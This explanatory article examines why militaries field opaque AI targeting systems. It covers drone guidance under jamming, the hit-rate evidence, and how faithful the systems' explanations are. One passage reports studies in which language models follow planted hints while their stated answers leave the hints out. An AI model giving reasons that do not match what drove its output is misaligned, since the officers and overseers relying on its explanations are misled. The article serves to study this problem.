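# Why armed forces at war adopt AI systems they do not fully understand, and the safeguards proposed

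## What makes a military AI system hard to understand or predict

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that otherwise needs human perception or judgement, such as finding vehicles in satellite pictures, ranking possible targets or steering a drone. Many of the newer systems are opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output, even if they can see both. Armed forces now use opaque systems to help choose targets in war. Researchers, lawyers and officials disagree about why commanders accept these systems and which safeguards would help.

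In a hypothetical case, an officer at a headquarters looks at a satellite picture of a truck parked beside a warehouse. The software proposes attacking the truck as a missile launcher, with a confidence score of 0.91 and a one-line explanation, "shape and location match known launcher". The officer can accept or reject the proposal, but the screen does not show whether the shape or the location counted for more, or what the software would have proposed if the same truck had been beside a school.

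The Pentagon's Maven system combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence on troops, then presents a commander with options for a strike, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little insight into why the system had flagged each target.

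### Hand-written rules and learned models

The older way to automate a military task is to write rules for it. Many air defence systems work this way, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Sensors detect an incoming object, and the weapon fires if the object's speed and trajectory fall within limits a programmer chose. Anyone with the source code can read those limits and work out on paper whether a given object would set the weapon off. Software that advises commanders also began with rules. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the 1970s and describes early versions that relied on intricate decision trees, or branching chains of questions.

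Nobody writes rules for a learned model. To build a launcher recogniser, developers collect thousands of pictures, label each one "launcher" or "not launcher", and run a training procedure that sets the model's internal numbers. Most image recognisers are deep neural networks, which consist of many small calculating units in layers. A picture enters as a grid of numbers. Each unit takes some numbers x, multiplies them by its own weights w, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

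output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives a score for each category. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. The training procedure compares each score with the correct label, calculates the small change in every weight that would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more pictures. Developers usually stop the training before anyone uses the model, but some models keep learning in use, so their behaviour can change after people have checked it.

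Every step here is ordinary arithmetic, and the engineers can print out all the weights. But a network can hold millions of weights or more, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, like a wheel or a launch rail. The 0.91 comes from all of them together. The ICRC distinguishes neural networks from learning methods that store what they have learned in an organised structure, which a person can at least query. So learned models are not always opaque. A short decision tree fitted to data can be as readable as one a programmer wrote, and a hand-written program can grow too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

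An image recogniser can also learn to rely on whatever happens to appear with the labelled object in its training pictures. The ICRC's example is a recogniser trained on cats sitting on chairs, which may then miss cats elsewhere or label a chair as a cat. A launcher recogniser trained on pictures from one desert could fail in the same way in a northern port. Small changes to an input can change the output sharply, and usually no formal theory guarantees the system's behaviour, according to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). In one well-known experiment, researchers put small stickers on a stop sign and an image recogniser classified it as a speed limit sign.

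The explanation on the officer's screen solves less of this problem than it appears to. One common technique is to fit a second, simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to the opaque model's outputs and use the simpler model to explain them. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, points out that the result is an approximation and cites critics who say it offers "ersatz understanding". The simpler model may agree with the opaque one on most trucks but differ on the one the officer is assessing. According to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), systems with added explanations can be just as opaque in practice as systems without them.

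### Understandability, predictability and reliability

The vocabulary for these problems draws heavily on *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The study starts from the premise that an AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. A system can meet one of these demands without meeting the other, so each has its own name. Predictability is how far a given person can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. Understandability is how far a given person can grasp why a system behaves as it does.

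Reliability is a separate property. It is how often a system performs as required under stated conditions, as measured by tests. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) stresses that a reliability figure is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. For example, calling a launcher recogniser "95% reliable" is meaningless without stating whether false alarms count as failures or only missed launchers do, and whether the test pictures were taken on clear days.

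Weapons engineers long used only reliability standards. Predictability had to be defined only when those standards no longer sufficed for increasingly autonomous machines, according to *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Predictability is a matter of degree, and a highly predictable system can still behave badly. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability by the question "what will an AI system do?" and apply it to wrong outputs as well as right ones.

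The words "a given person" matter in both definitions. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) notes that predictability and understandability are not fixed or universally measurable. They vary with the environment and with the capacity of the person trying to understand the system.

The engineer who trained an image-recognition model knows what the training pictures looked like and how the model scored on tests, but may not know that drivers in the sector where it is used have recently started covering their loads. An operator who has used the system for six months could not explain any of the model's weights, but may have noticed that it flags too many trucks with wet tarpaulins, and so may predict its mistakes better than the engineer can.

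How much a commander must understand about a system is disputed. Marijan asks whether a commander must understand how each node of a system connects to the others. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, holds that commanders don't have to be programmers. They do have to know what will fall within the weapon's target profile, the general description that a target must match, and which unintended objects might also match it. The ICRC draws a comparison with guided bombs in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). To judge an attack, the user must know whether a bomb steers by laser or by satellite signal, because smoke can defeat laser guidance and false signals can defeat satellite guidance. The user does not need to understand the laser's optics.

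Investigators have to explain what a system did after it has been used, for example when a truck treated as a target turns out to have been a baker's van. Forecasts of the system's behaviour no longer help by then. According to Spazian and colleagues, an assessment after use has to establish why the system behaved as it did, why the effects followed, and whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated those effects. Investigators need stored records of the image, the model version and what the screen showed, which neither the operator nor the commander needed at the time.

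### Cases that pull the three apart

An anti-personnel land mine goes off when enough weight presses on its plate. This mechanism is simple and can be highly reliable, but the person who lays the mine does not know who will step on it, or when. The ICRC's 2019 report distinguishes between predictability in a narrow sense, knowing the process, and in a broad sense, knowing the outcome. Mines are highly predictable in the narrow sense and very unpredictable in the broad one. The same is true of some loitering weapons, which circle until they detect a particular type of radar signal and then dive on its source. The user knows exactly what kind of signal will trigger the dive, but not which radar it will come from, where that radar is or who is nearby. Full transparency about the mechanism would not solve this problem, because the missing knowledge concerns the weapon's surroundings.

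Tests can predict how an image recogniser will perform on average, but not whether it is right in a particular case. Suppose tests show that the officer's recogniser spots 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary trucks. In a district with 20 launchers and 2,000 ordinary trucks, the officer should expect about 19 correct flags and 40 false ones. That is a good forecast of the totals, but it doesn't show whether the flagged vehicle by the warehouse is a launcher. Although both test figures look excellent, only about a third of the flags are right, because ordinary trucks are so much more common than launchers. In a port with 10,000 ordinary trucks and 20 launchers, under 9% of the same recogniser's flags would be right.

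The score of 0.91 has the same weakness. The ICRC asks what it means for a self-driving car's software to label something "94% pedestrian", and finds no easy answer. If developers have checked the scores against results, 0.91 means about 91 in every 100 test pictures with that score were launchers. It describes a group of pictures taken under test conditions. If nobody has made that check, the score is only the output of the last layer.

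*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes predictability from reliability because a system can fail in predictable ways. A recogniser that fails whenever there is fog is unreliable in a foggy country, but a commander can plan around it. Mechanical equipment tends to fail in such repeatable ways. AI failures depend more on context and are harder to anticipate, according to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025). A system that fails unpredictably once in a thousand uses may be harder to use safely than one that fails far more often but in known conditions.

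Swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, can also be hard to predict, even when each drone follows simple rules. Suppose each of fifty drones follows three rules: keep ten metres from its neighbours, stay near the group, and move towards the strongest radar signal. One drone swerves round a pylon, its neighbours swerve to keep their distance, their neighbours do the same, and the swarm splits, leaving half of it closest to a radar in another town. Engineers call results like this, which none of the rules mentions, emergent behaviour. The ICRC argues that predictions about complex swarms can only be probabilities tied to expected conditions, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a weapon.

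### Software that advises and weapons that select targets

The officer with the truck is using a decision-support system, software that gives people information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The difference is who makes the final selection, however sophisticated the software is. For example, a weapon system that uses machine learning to detect and classify a target, then shows it to an operator who chooses whether to engage, is not autonomous in itself (Puscas, 2022, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

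A system's autonomy therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to understand. A mine contains no AI but counts as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, while Maven can be thoroughly opaque to its users even when a person approves each strike. The ICRC's 2019 report cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute survey that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, and 50 used automatic target recognition to advise an operator. Most of the autonomous systems ran on fairly simple rules.

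Opacity causes harm at different points in the two kinds of system. When a system proposes targets, an officer judges one target at a time and can refuse it, so a mistaken proposal has to get past a person before it kills anyone. That protection depends on whether the person really checks, and the targeter Manson describes gives reason to doubt it. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, over the whole area and time it is active, with no later review unless the designers have built one in. Wood and colleagues insist that criticism of one kind of system does not always apply to the other.

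### The three duties in attack

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds all sides in a war. It places three main duties on people who plan or carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to attack only combatants and military objectives, and never to aim at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose the weapon and method that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that going ahead would break the other duties.

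Before a strike, an officer has to judge whether the truck is a launcher, who is in the warehouse, and what the blast will do. If those judgements rest on a forecast that nobody can explain, it is unclear whether the officer has made them at all. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute, opens with the question of whether an AI process with an unexplainable outcome can count as discriminating. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing", and that a proper weapons review, the legal check that states carry out before use, should stop it.

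The duty of precautions requires only what is "feasible", though, which means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. A check that takes an hour may be feasible before a planned raid and impossible with a missile in the air. To limit this flexibility, the ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse the user from a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed, but what the law requires still depends partly on how much time the officer has.

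### The argument from combat pressure

From these pieces one can build an argument that war itself pushes armed forces towards systems they do not understand. It has four premises.

1. Opaque models do the hardest combat tasks best.
2. Combat leaves time only for short explanations and brief checks.
3. An edge over the enemy seems worth extra risk.
4. War weakens testing.

Therefore forces at war will field systems that they understand less than they would accept in peace.

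*AI, Trust, and Teaming* argues that pressure for more advanced systems is likely to make them more opaque, and Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers have argued for a version of this view. An officer with little time may have to act on a score of 0.91 and a single line of text. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, Maven's main contractor, claims that a system which cuts the time from detection to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. A commander who believes him will be reluctant to wait for a better explanation. Enemy attempts to deceive a system also complicate testing, and the ICRC counts them among the reasons that autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

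The argument that war leads armed forces to adopt AI systems they do not fully understand needs evidence that fighting changed what they were willing to accept, or at least what they were able to check. An army's use of an opaque system in a war does not prove this, since it might have accepted the same system in peacetime. The Pentagon, for example, launched Maven in 2017 to help analysts cope with drone footage, years before it used the system in the 2026 strikes on Iran.

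## Why difficult combat tasks favour less transparent models

The argument's first premise is that opaque models do the hardest combat tasks best. Kwik and van Engers (2021) make a detailed case for it in *Algorithmic fog of war*. In their account, armed forces automate to gain speed and to keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, not because they want opacity. The machines must then work in settings that nobody can fully describe in rules, so designers turn to machine learning, and learned models are harder to follow than written rules. The paper also argues that fully opaque weapons could break the law of armed conflict.

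### From jamming to machine learning

Military writers often describe a fight as a race between two decision cycles, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Handing even one stage to software shortens the whole cycle. Once one side does this, the other has to do the same or fall behind. People are also too slow to respond to an incoming missile.

A remotely controlled machine also depends on its link to the operator. Radio works badly underwater and underground, and an enemy can jam it elsewhere. A machine that can finish its task alone keeps working in all these places. Some advocates argue that software with a lower error rate than a soldier's would harm fewer civilians.

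Machines meant to work without a communications link will mostly operate in enemy trenches and towns, because a force rarely loses its link on ground that it holds and has mapped. In enemy trenches and towns, the sensors show only part of the scene, the scene changes while the software is still computing, and friendly troops, civilians and enemies all move about at once. By contrast, Israel's Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, ran autonomously only along the border with Gaza, which was well mapped and changed little.

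Aircraft can fly over a dense city almost as easily as over fields, but working out which of the vehicles below are military is far harder there. Ground robots also have trouble moving. In March 2025, Ukrainian companies had barely begun to work on autonomous navigation for them, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. By December 2026, a Ukrainian brigade had tried an AI navigation system on a ground robot in combat, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026).

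Kwik and van Engers, drawing on a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, write that designers give up writing rules when they cannot foresee every scene or how an opponent will adapt, or when people have a skill that they cannot put into words, such as riding a bicycle. Telling a truck from a missile launcher is another such skill, which a trained soldier can do at a glance without being able to list the measurements involved.

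A learned system can also become less predictable if developers let it keep learning in the field, so that it adapts to the enemy, or build in some randomness, so that the enemy cannot exploit a fixed pattern. A system can be opaque as a whole even if people understand each model inside it.

Much of this reasoning would also apply to a delivery robot in a crowded city, although war adds an enemy who cuts communications, hides and changes tactics. The argument therefore explains why some military tasks call for learned models, but it doesn't show that a force will accept a more opaque model for the same task in war than in peace. It also depends on how success is measured. Kwik and van Engers expect opaque models to spread if performance is the only measure, and they give reasons for using others.

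### A drone that loses its link

The clearest example comes from the war in Ukraine, where pilots wearing video goggles steer small quadcopters, called first-person-view (FPV) drones, into targets. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that block radio signals within roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second chases a truck that is driving away at 10 metres per second and carries a jammer with a 300-metre range. The drone gains only 10 metres on the truck each second, so the pilot has no control for the last 30 seconds, during which the truck travels 300 metres.

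In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who flew such drones for Ukraine, describes how pilots coped with losing the signal near the ground. They climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that its momentum would carry it there. This method is imprecise even against a fixed target such as a doorway, and useless against a truck that has driven off.

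With onboard guidance, a drone pilot finds a truck on the screen, places a box over it and flips a switch. From then on, a small computer on the drone has to work out, many times a second, where the truck is in the latest video frame.

A rule-based tracker can do this by storing the patch of pixels inside the box and comparing it with every nearby position in the next frame. For a position shifted by u pixels across and v pixels down, the program calculates

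D(u, v) = Σ [F(x + u, y + v) − T(x, y)]²

where T is the stored patch, F is the new frame, and the sum runs over all the pixels in the patch. A perfect match gives D = 0. The program steers towards the position with the smallest D, and if even the smallest value exceeds a limit chosen by the programmer, it reports the target as lost. An engineer can replay the flight afterwards, read off every value of D and see why the drone turned left.

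The approach breaks down as the scene changes. As the drone closes from 300 metres to 30, the truck becomes ten times as wide on the screen. When the truck turns, the camera shows its side instead of its rear. The programmer can have the program replace the stored patch with the latest match, but then small errors add up, and the box may creep off the truck and onto a hedge. If smoke hides the truck for two seconds, the program can search where the truck should be if it kept moving steadily, but it will choose whatever differs least from the stored patch, which might be a bus.

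Developers of a learned tracker train a network instead of writing these rules. They show it many pairs of pictures and train it to give high scores to pairs that show the same vehicle at different distances and angles, and low scores to pairs that show different vehicles. On the drone, the network scores each part of the new frame against the boxed picture. It has a much better chance of finding the truck again after the smoke clears, because its training included trucks seen from the side and half hidden. But if it picks the bus, an engineer can see that the bus scored 0.8 and the truck 0.7 but can't tell why. Engineers usually respond by adding pictures of buses and training the network again, which may also change how the tracker handles other vehicles.

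Some products combine the two methods. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module for about $50 to $100, in which one algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. But when a drone has to find a target that no pilot has marked, a rule-based program has no image patch to compare. The drone needs a general description of a target such as a military truck, and the practical way to get one is to train a neural network on thousands of examples. Software from another Ukrainian firm, ZIR System, recognises tanks, artillery and infantry as well as civilian cars and minivans, and its developers trained it on open-source data.

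Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct because the pilot can no longer intervene. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. The distances are growing even for small drones. The range of the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics' lock-on software grew from 400 metres in its early versions to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025, according to The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

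### Hit rates with and without AI guidance

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews rather than a controlled trial, though several people in different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. Some of the companies sell the guidance. A strike counts as a success if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", so it probably hits the tank but not necessarily its weak point. Interviewees put the success rate at 10–15% for ordinary hand-flown missions and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots, so part of the gain comes from replacing average pilots.

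Jajcay logged his team's sorties, all hand-flown, over six months in 2024 and 2025. He counted hits on 43% of sorties, or between 20% and 30% if he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference. Enemy jamming brought down 31%. If guidance had turned every jammed sortie into a hit, the team's rate would have been 74%, close to the figure in the CSIS interviews. If the jammed sorties had only done as well as the others, it would have been about 62%. Either way, guidance that overcame jamming would have brought a large gain. But most of the team's targets had already been hit by another weapon, so the log may overstate how well hand-flown drones perform.

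The best-documented trial took place in Ukraine in 2026. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, sets out the rules. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts in the trial, which the ministry ran with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits were enough to pass, and six of the seven manufacturers passed.

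This is good evidence that the technology works on a moving vehicle, but it is little evidence of the hit rate. A drone that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, and one that hits 70% of the time would pass nearly four times out of five. The ministry did not mention jamming or any comparison with hand-flown drones. It also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but a force that buys many more guided drones will record more hits even if each drone is no more accurate.

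Reported results for individual products vary widely. Helsing's HX-2, a German strike drone, hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, according to a Ukrainian document obtained by the newspaper Welt (Militarnyi, *German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*). Helsing cites hit rates close to 100% in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. The Ukrainian sample is small, and five hits in 14 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%. The document listed unstable video and awkward touch controls among the problems. Bloomberg's sources said some AI components were missing from the drones, so the figure may not measure AI guidance at all (European Pravda, *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, 2026). A rate of "over 70%" for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, comes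 from a sales pamphlet (DroneXL, 2026).

The New York Times reports that Russian jammers stopped two hand-flown drones sent at a warehouse near the Russian border, and that an AI-guided Bumblebee drone then hit it after losing its signal on the way down. A pilot told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. But officers in the brigade that attacked the warehouse called AI-guided weapons brittle and less accurate than drones under skilled human control. Their view conflicts with the CSIS figures for skilled pilots, unless they meant flights without jamming.

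Together, these reports make it likely that onboard guidance outperforms an average pilot, and any pilot who has lost signal. But they are better evidence for automation than for opaque models. Some compare guided drones with hand-flown ones, and others give results for guided drones alone. None compares a learned tracker with a rule-based one, which is the comparison needed to test whether difficult combat tasks favour less transparent models.

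### Whether accuracy requires opacity

A 2016 chart from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, illustrated the belief that people must give up understanding to gain accuracy. It appeared in a call for proposals for a programme on explainable AI, and placed deep networks high on performance and low on explainability, with decision trees the other way round. The programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to make models easier to explain while keeping their performance high. It funded work on explaining deep networks and on models that people could read from the start.

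In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called the chart fictional because it showed no data and its axes measured nothing. In her view, people who believe in the trade-off stop looking for readable models, then conclude that none exist because they haven't found any. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. On records from Florida, a model made of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

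Rudin argues that many data sets allow a large number of different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably contains one simple enough to read. Readability can also eventually improve accuracy. For example, if developers can see that a launcher recogniser relies on desert sand, they can correct the training pictures. If they see only a score, they may not notice the problem until the system is used at a northern port.

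Her argument is strongest for tabular data, in which each column already has a meaning. Air defence systems use this kind of data when they check speed and trajectory readings against fixed limits. Each limit applies directly to a column, and engineers can debate whether it is set correctly.

Readable rules are hard to apply to pictures because the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. If a truck in the picture moves slightly to the left, thousands of pixel values change while the truck stays the same. Before a readable rule can apply, the pixels have to be converted into features such as wheels, a cab and a launch rail. Networks can learn this conversion, but people struggle to write it by hand. In 2019 Rudin and her colleagues built a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored parts of training pictures, so that a user can see which beak or wing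 it matched. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than similar ordinary networks. But a deep network still calculates which parts count as similar, so the user can see which parts matched but not why.

Research from 2025 supports her argument about tabular data, with a qualification. Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of interpretable model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In the same year, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a large network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, which clearly outperformed earlier methods on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. If that lead holds, her argument will no longer be reliable for small tables. Neither team tested its models on military data.

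Making a model smaller doesn't make it transparent. Ukrainian developers train compact models on small data sets so that the software will run on cheap chips, but CSIS warns that the models' black-box nature makes outcomes in combat unpredictable.

Nathan Gabriel Wood, the philosopher who wrote *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, raises a different objection, that many military systems are so simple that opacity isn't a problem. The survey of autonomous weapons that the ICRC cited supports this, and even the Ukrainian drones have some functions this simple. One widely used targeting system, the VGI-9, has a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. This removes some of the harm from jamming, and a pilot can understand it from a one-sentence explanation.

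### What the buyer compares

The trade-off between transparency and performance is most convincing where software must find or re-find a target in video without a pilot. Rule-based software fails at this task for easily understood reasons, and the interpretable networks still contain a deep network.

The case for less transparent models is much less convincing for flying through a jammed area, intercepting objects by speed and heading, or ranking targets once their type, position and last sighting are in a table. A readable model is possible for ranking from such a table, although its answers would still depend on an opaque recogniser if one filled in the "type" column.

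Countering jamming doesn't always require AI. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam, and its pilot stays in control until impact. But according to Jajcay, the cable can snag, the drone cannot easily circle or turn back, supplies were short in 2025, and ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price. A commander may have good reasons to prefer a learned tracker, but they concern cost, supply and handling as much as accuracy.

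Armed forces also have their own reasons to want models they can understand. Kwik and van Engers quote the maxim "you cannot fix what you cannot understand", and point out that a flaw in one system exists in every identical copy. A brigade that loses thirty drones to the same decoy wants to know what fooled them, but in practice it is quicker to add pictures of the decoy to the training data and retrain. Ukrainian engineers retrain constantly as camouflage changes, so an engineer who has worked out how last month's model behaves may have to start again with its replacement.

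Building a more transparent model takes expert time, while open-source vision models are free and already work tolerably well. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that 46 AI products, including target-recognition and guidance modules, were on sale to units through the Ukrainian state's Brave1 marketplace. Manufacturers may also encrypt their drones' software so that Russian engineers cannot copy it from a wreck. This presumably also makes it harder for the unit that bought the software to inspect it, even if the underlying model is simple.

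The 2026 trial gave manufacturers no reason to offer a more transparent model. Passing depended on hits, so a tracker that engineers could follow step by step would have earned the same recommendation as one that nobody could explain. Neither manufacturer would have had to show that a simpler model could not do the job. A peacetime buyer can overlook that question too, but has more time to commission the comparison. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times that the country had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk defeat.

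## How time pressure shortens the explanations people get

Adults read about four words a second, so an officer with four seconds to approve a strike can take in about 16 words. The line on the hypothetical officer's screen, "shape and location match known launcher", uses six of them. A language model, software that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it, can produce 2,000 words of reasoning before it answers a question, which would take more than eight minutes to read. When a decision has to come within seconds, it is hard to dispute the claim, part of the argument's second premise, that combat leaves time only for short explanations. It is less clear how much harm the shortening does.

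A simplified explanation is a short account of an output that leaves out part of what produced it. A faithful explanation reports what actually determined the output. If the launcher recogniser relied almost entirely on the warehouse beside the truck, "mostly the warehouse" is both simplified and faithful. A page about wheels and launch rails would be unfaithful if the recogniser had not used them. A reader can see how long an explanation is but can't tell from the screen whether it is faithful.

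### Where the reasons come from

Explanations can be visual, verbal or numerical, and can cover a whole model or a single result, according to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles by Zhang, An and colleagues (2025). An officer who has to judge one truck needs an explanation of a single result.

For pictures, this is often a heat map that highlights the regions with the most influence on the score. One way to make a heat map is to cover each region in turn and run the model again:

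importance of region = score for whole picture − score with that region covered

Suppose the truck's score of 0.91 falls to 0.85 with the cab covered and to 0.40 with the warehouse covered. The cab gets an importance of 0.06 and the warehouse 0.51, so the warehouse shows up bright red. This should make the officer suspicious, but the map doesn't show whether the roof, the shadow or something else about the warehouse raised the score. The map can also leave important parts dark. If either the cab or the launch rail alone is enough for a high score, covering one at a time doesn't lower it, so neither lights up.

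*Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021) describes an experiment in which people labelled the emotions in voice clips with an AI's help. They rated highlighting as only marginally more helpful than no explanation, and it did not improve their answers. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, warn in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that explanations of object detection often get worse when the data change. A heat map that was informative last month may mislead after the enemy changes its camouflage.

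The simpler model that developers fit to an opaque one serves as a stand-in for it. To explain one result, a program makes many altered versions of the input, such as the same truck parked further from the warehouse, and records the opaque model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula or rule to those scores by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ w(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f(z) is the opaque model's score for the altered version z, g(z) is the stand-in's score, and w(z) gives more weight to versions close to the original. Developers keep g simple so that people can read it, but a rule with two conditions cannot reproduce everything a large network does.

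A language model can explain a recommendation in fluent prose, but it generates the explanation as it does any other text, so the stated reason may not match the calculation behind the recommendation. If a separate recogniser scored a truck and passed on only the score and a few facts, the language model could still write a plausible sentence about the truck's shape and location without any information about what the recogniser relied on.

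### A stand-in that agrees nine times in ten

Suppose a unit's software uses an opaque model to recommend 200 vehicles for attack and a stand-in rule to explain the recommendations. The rule classes a vehicle as a launcher if it has a long flat bed and stands near a known launch site, and otherwise as an ordinary truck. It agrees with the model on 90% of these vehicles, but the screen shows the same line beside all 200: "main factors: shape, location".

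The model classed all 200 vehicles as launchers, so the rule must have classed about 20 of them (10%) as ordinary trucks. The model flagged those 20 for some reason other than the combination in the rule. Some may still be launchers, because the model can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. But an officer who checks the shape and location of those vehicles is checking the wrong things.

The officer can't pick out the 20 mismatches, because the screen shows the model's answer but not the rule's. The officer can't apply the rule by hand either, because the line names two factors without giving the limits for "long" and "near". An analyst who re-examined ten of the 200 at random would find no mismatches about one time in three. The software has both answers, so developers could make it show when they differ.

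A stand-in can also have a high agreement figure and still be useless. In the earlier example of a district with 20 launchers and 2,000 ordinary trucks, the recogniser flags about 59 vehicles and passes over 1,961. A rule that classed every vehicle as an ordinary truck would agree with the recogniser 97% of the time and explain none of the flags. The figure is useful to the officer only if developers measure agreement on the flagged vehicles.

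Even then, 20 is a minimum. Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a stand-in can match an opaque model almost perfectly while using completely different features. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, built a simple model of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that agreement between two models' answers doesn't show that they use the same information. In the same way, the opaque model might have relied on tyre marks in all 200 pictures, including the 180 on which the rule agreed with it.

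### Whether language models' reasons match their answers

Researchers test the reasons that language models give by planting a misleading hint. They might tell the model that a professor favours answer C to a multiple-choice question, or include a supposedly leaked answer key. If the model then chooses C, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran such tests on 12 models with publicly available weights. These models write a long reasoning text before the answer that users normally read. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Words connected with the hint appeared in both texts in 32.4% of these cases, only in the reasoning text in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have found no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. The share of cases with such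 words only in the reasoning text ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

An officer in a hurry has time to read only the answer, and so would miss a hint mentioned only in the reasoning text. How often the answer left out the hint depended on the kind of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, it appeared in both texts in 58.8% of cases. When it was the model's own supposed earlier answer, it appeared only in the reasoning text in 72.2% of cases. A targeting system could fail in the same way if a language model received an earlier, mistaken assessment of the truck, repeated it, and gave the truck's shape as the reason.

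Young's percentages are rough because they rest on a keyword search, which misses paraphrases and may count a word such as "source" that has nothing to do with the hint. The cases can also include mistakes that a model would have made without any hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) suggests how much the method matters. When one language model graded the reasoning, it rated 69.7% of it as faithful, while a process that combined text patterns with another model rated 82.6% as faithful. The two methods ranked the models in the same order, and both rated a substantial share of the reasoning as unfaithful.

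Newer methods examine the model's internal calculations as well as its text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the internal numbers at each step of the reasoning into words, then train a classifier to find where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The translation adds more to read, so it would suit an engineer or investigator better than an officer with four seconds. The classifier's result could fit in a word or two on the officer's screen, if it were accurate enough on military data.

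### Experiments with soldiers

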